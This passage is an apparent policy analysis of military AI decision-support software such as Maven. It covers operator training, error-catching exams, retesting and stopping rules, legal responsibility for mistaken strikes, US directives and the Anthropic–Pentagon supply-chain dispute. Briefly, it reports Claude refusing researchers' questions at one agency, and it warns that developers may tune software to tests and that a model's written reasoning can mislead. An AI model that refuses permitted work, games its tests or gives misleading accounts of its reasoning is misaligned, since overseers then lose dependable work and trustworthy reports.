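Many soldiers already had the Maven software when the Army began building training for it. The Army trained instructors for a week in February 2026 and was developing a standard eight-hour practical course for operators (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training*). Its staff college planned to add Maven to the core curriculum for mid-career officers. The official leading the training plan said the Army was fielding Maven so fast that it had to deliver training as quickly as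 possible.

Stenson describes no exam or pass mark for operators. Eight hours of training is enough to learn the menus and practise a few tasks, but it may also give people just enough experience to trust the system too much, as in the nine-country experiment.

Probasco and colleagues recommend classroom and practical training, plus a formal qualification and demanding exams for people whose tools support lethal decisions. They name the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency as an early leader in certifying users.

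An exam could contain 30 correct recommendations and ten wrong ones. Candidates pass if they catch at least eight of the wrong ones and reject no more than three of the correct ones. The second condition stops people from passing by rejecting everything. Someone who normally catches half of wrong recommendations has about a 5% chance of catching at least eight, while someone who normally catches 90% has a 93% chance. But people are more alert in an exam than on a quiet night shift, so the unit should also plant an occasional error in routine exercises.

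Each unit also needs someone users can report problems to. Probasco and colleagues suggest a responsible-AI officer, modelled on the safety officers that units already have. Each main part of Britain's defence ministry has named a senior leader to a similar role (UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025)).

### When earlier tests stop being valid

A test result applies to one version of the software, used with particular data and users. An update can change how readily a classifier flags an object, and a new data feed may report ammunition in pallets instead of shells. Either change can cause software that passed its tests to make bad recommendations.

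Replacing a language model is a bigger change, and the Pentagon may have to make it in Maven because of its dispute with Anthropic. Suppose the old model gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 40 wrong, but they share only ten of those errors. The new model is better on average, yet it makes 30 mistakes that the old one didn't, and users who have learned where the old model fails won't expect them. Testers should run both models on the same cases and examine the 70 on which only one was right. They also need to retest the standing instructions written for the old model, since small changes in wording can have large effects, as in Touchent's crisis experiment.

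Units should agree in advance what will trigger a new test or a suspension:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The developer releases an update | Rerun the standard tests before any headquarters installs it |
| A new language model replaces the old one | Compare both on the same cases, repeat the test with users, and tell them what has changed |
| The unit moves to a new region or adds a data source | Work by hand alongside the software until local results are in |
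| Random checks find more errors than the agreed limit | Suspend the affected function |
| Logs stop, or an application behaves oddly | Disconnect it and investigate |
| Reviewers approve a hospital or school that the software proposed as a target | Suspend target recommendations immediately, whatever the average error rate |

The contract must require the developer to announce every change and keep the previous version available. Testers should keep some test cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers may tune the software to the test. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* argues for repeated tests of this kind, including tests of how well people and AI work together.

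A user who reads about an update may not understand it. When Tesla changed its driver-assistance software in a 2023 recall, it offered drivers a written summary that was easy to ignore. A military unit can require a short practical test before it restores users' access to the updated system.

Probasco and colleagues also want the Pentagon to keep a central record of AI failures and user mistakes, and to publish some of the reports. In April 2025 the Pentagon was still working out how to document these problems. Without a shared record, each headquarters may have to discover the same fault for itself, but publishing reports may help an enemy deceive the software.

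### Practising without it

Suspending software is realistic only if people can do the work without it. During the Army's 2026 exercise in California, some soldiers lost access to parts of NGC2 because of connection problems. Others were still learning to use their new tablets and kept maps on whiteboards as a backup, which would also work if the network failed.

Staff numbers matter as much as equipment. Suppose six officers used to write supply orders, and software lets two do the job. If the software fails, those two can do about a third of the work by hand. The headquarters must be able to call back the other four or decide beforehand which orders come first. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco warn that leaders may underestimate how many people and how much time decisions still need, and leave the force less able to cope with a failure.

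A drill should begin without notice, at a busy time, and last long enough for the staff's saved copies to go out of date. Some drills should leave the screen working but stop updating its data, because a map that looks normal but is six hours old may do more harm than a blank one. The unit should record how long the staff take to notice that the data is old.

### Accepting a resupply tool

Suppose the brigade wants to adopt the ammunition tool described earlier. For 30 days, supply officers write orders for the 12 batteries as usual, and the brigade delivers what they order. The tool drafts its own orders from the same reports, but nobody sends them. A separate team checks the drafts, including 40 to which testers have added errors.

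The test produces 360 pairs, each made up of a real order and a draft. The testers later work out which orders and drafts would have left a battery with less than a day's supply of shells. They count the shells each battery needed as well as those it fired, because a battery that has run out stops firing.

| Measure | Threshold, set before the trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orders that would leave a battery short | At most 2%, and fewer than by hand | Tool 7 (1.9%), officers 18 (5%) |
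| Time for a day's orders, including checks | At least 30% less than by hand | 40 minutes instead of 90 |
| Missing or altered reports that the tool marks as doubtful | All 59 in a separate test | 59 |
| Planted errors that officers catch | At least 32 of 40 | 26 |

Both methods fail in four cases, only the tool fails in three, and only the officers fail in 14. If the methods were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance only about once in 80 trials. The evidence is a little weaker than that because one battle can cause shortages in several batteries at once. The tool has also only just passed, since its true shortage rate could be nearly 4%.

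The brigade still can't accept the tool, because its officers missed 14 of the 40 planted errors. The developers change the tool to show the stock each battery should have, given its deliveries and firing, next to the stock it reported. In a second test with 40 new errors, the officers catch 35. The testers also find that all three of the tool's own failures came on the first day of heavy fighting, so the brigade bars its use on such days. The tool can now enter service with that restriction.

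The brigade should set the length of the trial in advance. It may end the trial early if the results are dangerous, but not because they look good, since even a poor tool will sometimes perform well for a week by chance.

Once the tool is in service, officers write a random 50 of each week's 84 orders by hand before seeing its drafts. They count a draft as wrong if it differs from theirs by more than 15% and the original reports show that the tool made the mistake. In the trial, 5% of drafts were wrong by this measure. The stopping rule suspends the tool if a week's sample contains seven or more wrong drafts, or if one of the tool's mistakes leaves a battery with no shells. At the trial error rate, the weekly limit would cause a needless suspension about once in 85 weeks. If the error rate rose to 20%, the limit would have a 90% chance of catching it in the first week. A rise to 10% would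 take about a month to detect on average.

After a suspension, the staff write all orders by hand until the developers find the cause and a corrected version passes the same tests on new cases.

The weekly check takes about 375 minutes, which is more than the 350 minutes the tool saves. This is acceptable for a month or two, especially as the tool causes fewer shortages and the check keeps officers in practice. If results stay good, the brigade could check 20 orders a week and suspend the tool after four wrong drafts. This would give a net saving of about 200 minutes a week, but the chance of catching a rise in the share of wrong drafts to 20% in the first week would fall from 90% to 59%.

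## Rules and responsibility for decisions made with AI

Software that has passed its tests can still recommend a strike on the wrong building. Suppose it labels a clinic as an enemy headquarters, based on a drone image and a ten-year-old database entry. An analyst confirms the label without opening the entry, and a commander approves the strike.

| Who | Part in the mistake | How they may answer for it |
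|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Confirmed the label without opening the entry | Discipline, or a charge of neglecting a duty |
| Commander | Approved the strike | Discipline or loss of command; a war crimes charge only for intent or, in some courts, recklessness |
| Developer | Left the entry's age off the screen | Loss of the contract; victims would struggle to sue in US courts |
| Testing authority | Cleared the software without trying it on old records | An internal inquiry |
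| State | Carried out the strike through its forces | A duty to make reparation if the strike broke international law |

### What the law requires before a strike

The law of armed conflict gives people who plan attacks three main duties. Distinction requires them to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Precaution requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, which includes doing everything feasible to verify the target, choosing weapons and timing that reduce harm, and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties. The United States hasn't ratified it but accepts the basic duties as customary law.

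These duties stay the same when the evidence comes through software. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, so there is no minimum confidence score and planners don't have to be certain. Staff with six hours to check a fixed building must do more than a crew with 30 seconds to stop a missile. Software can also make more checks feasible. If comparing a target with newer images takes seconds, a commander will find it hard to justify skipping the comparison.

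The drone image of the clinic may show only parked cars and an aerial, and the database entry shows only that somebody thought the building was a headquarters ten years ago. Neither establishes how people use it now, and neither does a high confidence score from an image classifier. To verify its current use, the analyst would need a recent source and would have to look for contrary evidence in other databases and on the no-strike list. Under the 1977 treaty, planners must presume that a normally civilian building, such as a house or school, is civilian if doubt remains about its use.

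A wrong label also distorts the proportionality assessment, because an estimate of civilian harm usually assumes that the label is correct. Suppose the screen shows an estimate of two deaths among passers-by. If there is a 10% chance that the building is a clinic, and a strike would kill all 40 people inside, that possibility adds four deaths to the expected toll. Staff need to resolve the doubt before they weigh proportionality, since a military advantage can't justify attacking a clinic that is only treating patients.

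### When nobody intended the mistake

Existing law already makes commanders responsible for their own decisions to approve strikes, whatever tools their staff used. Some cite this as a reason not to write new rules, but the legal doctrine of command responsibility is narrower. It makes commanders criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that they knew or should have known about and failed to prevent or punish. Software can't commit a crime, so the doctrine applies only if a person, such as an analyst, committed one.

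An honest mistake is rarely a war crime. The US military disciplined 16 people over the 2015 bombing of the Kunduz hospital but brought no criminal charges, and it punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul. Holding individuals responsible was therefore difficult before current AI, but software can make it harder. The commander can say that the analyst confirmed the target, the analyst can blame the software, and the developer can blame the data. All three may have relied on each other reasonably, though in the clinic example the analyst skipped an obvious check.

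Blame depends heavily on what each person saw. A commander who approved a strike after reading a warning about old records is more to blame than one whose screen hid the warning. Investigators therefore need a log of what was on the screen as well as who approved the strike.

Senior officers can also be responsible for the error rate they accept. Kahn and colleagues cite later reporting on Israel's Lavender system to argue that early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think the way Lavender was used reflected the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If so, much of the responsibility lies with the people who set those levels.

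Victims have little chance of holding a developer liable in US courts. After the Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, some victims' relatives sued the US government and companies that had worked on the ship's Aegis system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected the claims because US law bars lawsuits over combat in wartime. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranian victims to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, without admitting legal liability.

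### Directive 3000.09 and what it leaves out

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09) is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate" by a number of seconds or a list of checks. It also requires realistic testing, and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Michael Horowitz, a co-author of the West Point study who was then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive doesn't ban any particular weapon, according to Breaking Defense.

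The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. These include weapons, such as missile launchers, that find and rank possible targets for the operator. A separate program that gives a headquarters the same ranking generally isn't covered, because it isn't a weapon.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, call this a critical gap. They argue that policymakers have neglected such software because they assume a person who approves each strike is exercising judgement, when the software has already narrowed the choices. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive in four ways:

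- name one person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement in which AI helped to generate the target
- require operators to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage
- keep logs and the model's written reasoning
- review the software's legality as a "means or method of warfare", as lawyers already do for weapons.

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes the broader change of treating all the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right.

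The best objection to extending the directive is that platforms like Maven are also used to plan convoys and count spare parts. If the whole platform counted as a weapon, a minor update to its supply software might need a weapons review. The Pentagon could avoid this by applying the rules only to functions that nominate or rank targets. Naming an accountable person is also a good idea, but only if that person has the time and sources to check the target. Otherwise, they would be blamed for errors they had no way to catch. A log of the data the model used and the evidence officers opened would be more useful than the model's written reasoning, which can be misleading.

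The 2023 text may already be out of date. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required it to review the text every year. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the 3 September deadline. The memorandum calls for AI that respects the chain of command, but it doesn't mention decision-support systems or automation bias. It makes commanders accountable for protecting Americans' privacy and civil liberties, but that passage doesn't cover mistaken strikes abroad.

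The Pentagon had also revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the new version. According to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, it describes a move from systems in which people initiate actions to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements are compatible because the official was describing current practice, while the doctrine describes a possible future. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them. The latest public edition dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check how the rules for officers have changed.

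### Faster adoption, and what Congress can see

In an AI strategy issued in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to adopt AI at "wartime speed". According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the strategy and similar policies under the previous administration reflect a judgement that moving slowly is worse than leaving some safety and oversight problems unresolved. The strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. Under such wording, a supplier can't forbid a use that the law allows.

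Congress has asked for information about autonomous weapons but has left the Pentagon to decide how much human review they need. An enacted provision, summarised in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees within 30 days when it waives Directive 3000.09. The notice must describe the system, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's expected length. But if the directive doesn't apply to software that only recommends targets, the Pentagon can use such software without a waiver, and Congress gets no notice.

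Another provision, Section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, could reach further because it covers AI models whether or not they are part of a weapon. It provides for a Pentagon team to develop a standard way of assessing them, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want more money for testing in the meantime. Americans for Responsible Innovation want Congress to require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract. Developers would have to list the tests they had done, the data they had used, known failures and suitable uses. In the clinic example, the testing authority could have learned from such a list that nobody had tried the software on old records.

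It has also become harder to tell who runs these systems. In September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", and the Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent notes that the new term doesn't change AI regulations or mark a technical advance. Cameron Stanley said the office's programmes and partnerships would continue without interruption. But the office's redesigned website no longer named most of its leaders, and an anonymous source said that Maven's programme director, Colonel Molly Solsbury, had left the post.

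Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, said that who runs a programme like Maven "isn't a minor detail". Military investigators can presumably still find out who approved a software update, but members of Congress and officers who use Maven may need to know before anything goes wrong, so that they can report a fault or question a change.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons and the surveillance of Americans, while Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026). Neither restriction would have stopped Claude from helping to recommend targets for a person to approve, so the strike on the clinic could have happened the same way even if the Pentagon had accepted both.

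On 3 March 2026, Hegseth barred Anthropic's products from the Pentagon's supply chain under two laws. Anthropic challenged the decisions in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Whose conduct the law covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the court thought the Pentagon acted | Retaliation for the company's public statements | The company's refusal of a contract term |
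| Result | Designation invalid, with a permanent injunction | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

*Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the California judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security. The appeals court didn't reject the California judge's reading of the first law. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the appeals court held that the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, defines the risk more broadly and doesn't require hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought the second law did require hostile intent.

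The Pentagon mainly argued that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the Pentagon cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. The majority found the concern reasonable.

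The evidence had weaknesses. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

The appeals ruling may not be final. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (*Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Adevărul's Romanian summary of reports by Reuters and Al Jazeera). The company warned that the ruling puts US firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (*Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, Law360). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic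 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, since it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Claude was in use on classified military systems before the dispute. The Pentagon gave itself until 30 September 2026 to end all activities involving Anthropic, but it is not publicly clear whether it had removed the company's models from classified work by then. According to Mondaq, contractors must remove the models only when a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

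The June memorandum extended the policy to other suppliers. Agencies must make sure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company can disable or substantially change an AI system the military depends on. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), interprets this as covering companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

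### Whether suppliers should set limits

The case against supplier limits is that commanders and elected officials are accountable for military operations, while a company's executives answer mainly to its owners. The case for them is that the developer may know more than the buyer about where a model fails, and a buyer in a hurry may not ask about those failures.

Limits on how a model may be used are easier to plan for when the buyer learns about them early. If a contract rules out autonomous weapons from the start, the Pentagon can buy another model for that job, but if a model refuses a request in the middle of an operation, staff may have no time to replace it. Suppliers should therefore state their limits before the sale, and the military should test for unexpected refusals as it would for any other fault.

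Limits based on reliability are also easier to defend than limits based on a company's view of which operations are right. If a developer has never tested a model on infrared images, it should tell the buyer not to rely on the model for them. The buyer can then run its own tests and lift the restriction if the model passes. Testing can't settle whether the military should monitor Americans or let a machine choose whom to kill, so these questions belong mainly to legislators. A company can still reasonably decline to sell its product for such uses, especially while the law is unclear.

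A supplier's limits protect people only while the supplier is willing to lose the contract and no rival will accept the work. A legal limit would apply to every supplier, so it would remain in force when the Pentagon changed models.

### What international texts ask for

In the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, governments say that people who use military AI or approve its use should have enough training to understand its limits and "mitigate the risk of automation bias". This wording covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The United States launched the declaration, and nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. China and Russia have not joined. The declaration isn't legally binding, and a government could follow the training provision without measuring whether its officers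 catch wrong recommendations.

Government experts discussing autonomous weapons at the UN have produced a more demanding draft. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Under their provisional text of May 2025, states should "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This goes further than training, because a state can't detect over-reliance without checking how people respond to wrong advice. But the draft concerns autonomous weapons and may not cover software that only recommends targets, the same gap as in Directive 3000.09. The draft is also not binding, and any single state can block an agreement because the experts work by consensus.

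A separate series of summits, called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers military AI more broadly. At the 2024 summit in Seoul, about 60 countries endorsed a document saying that personnel should be able to understand, explain and trace what AI systems produce. Officers need this ability to catch wrong advice. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the final document. The United States and China did not. Neither document is legally binding.
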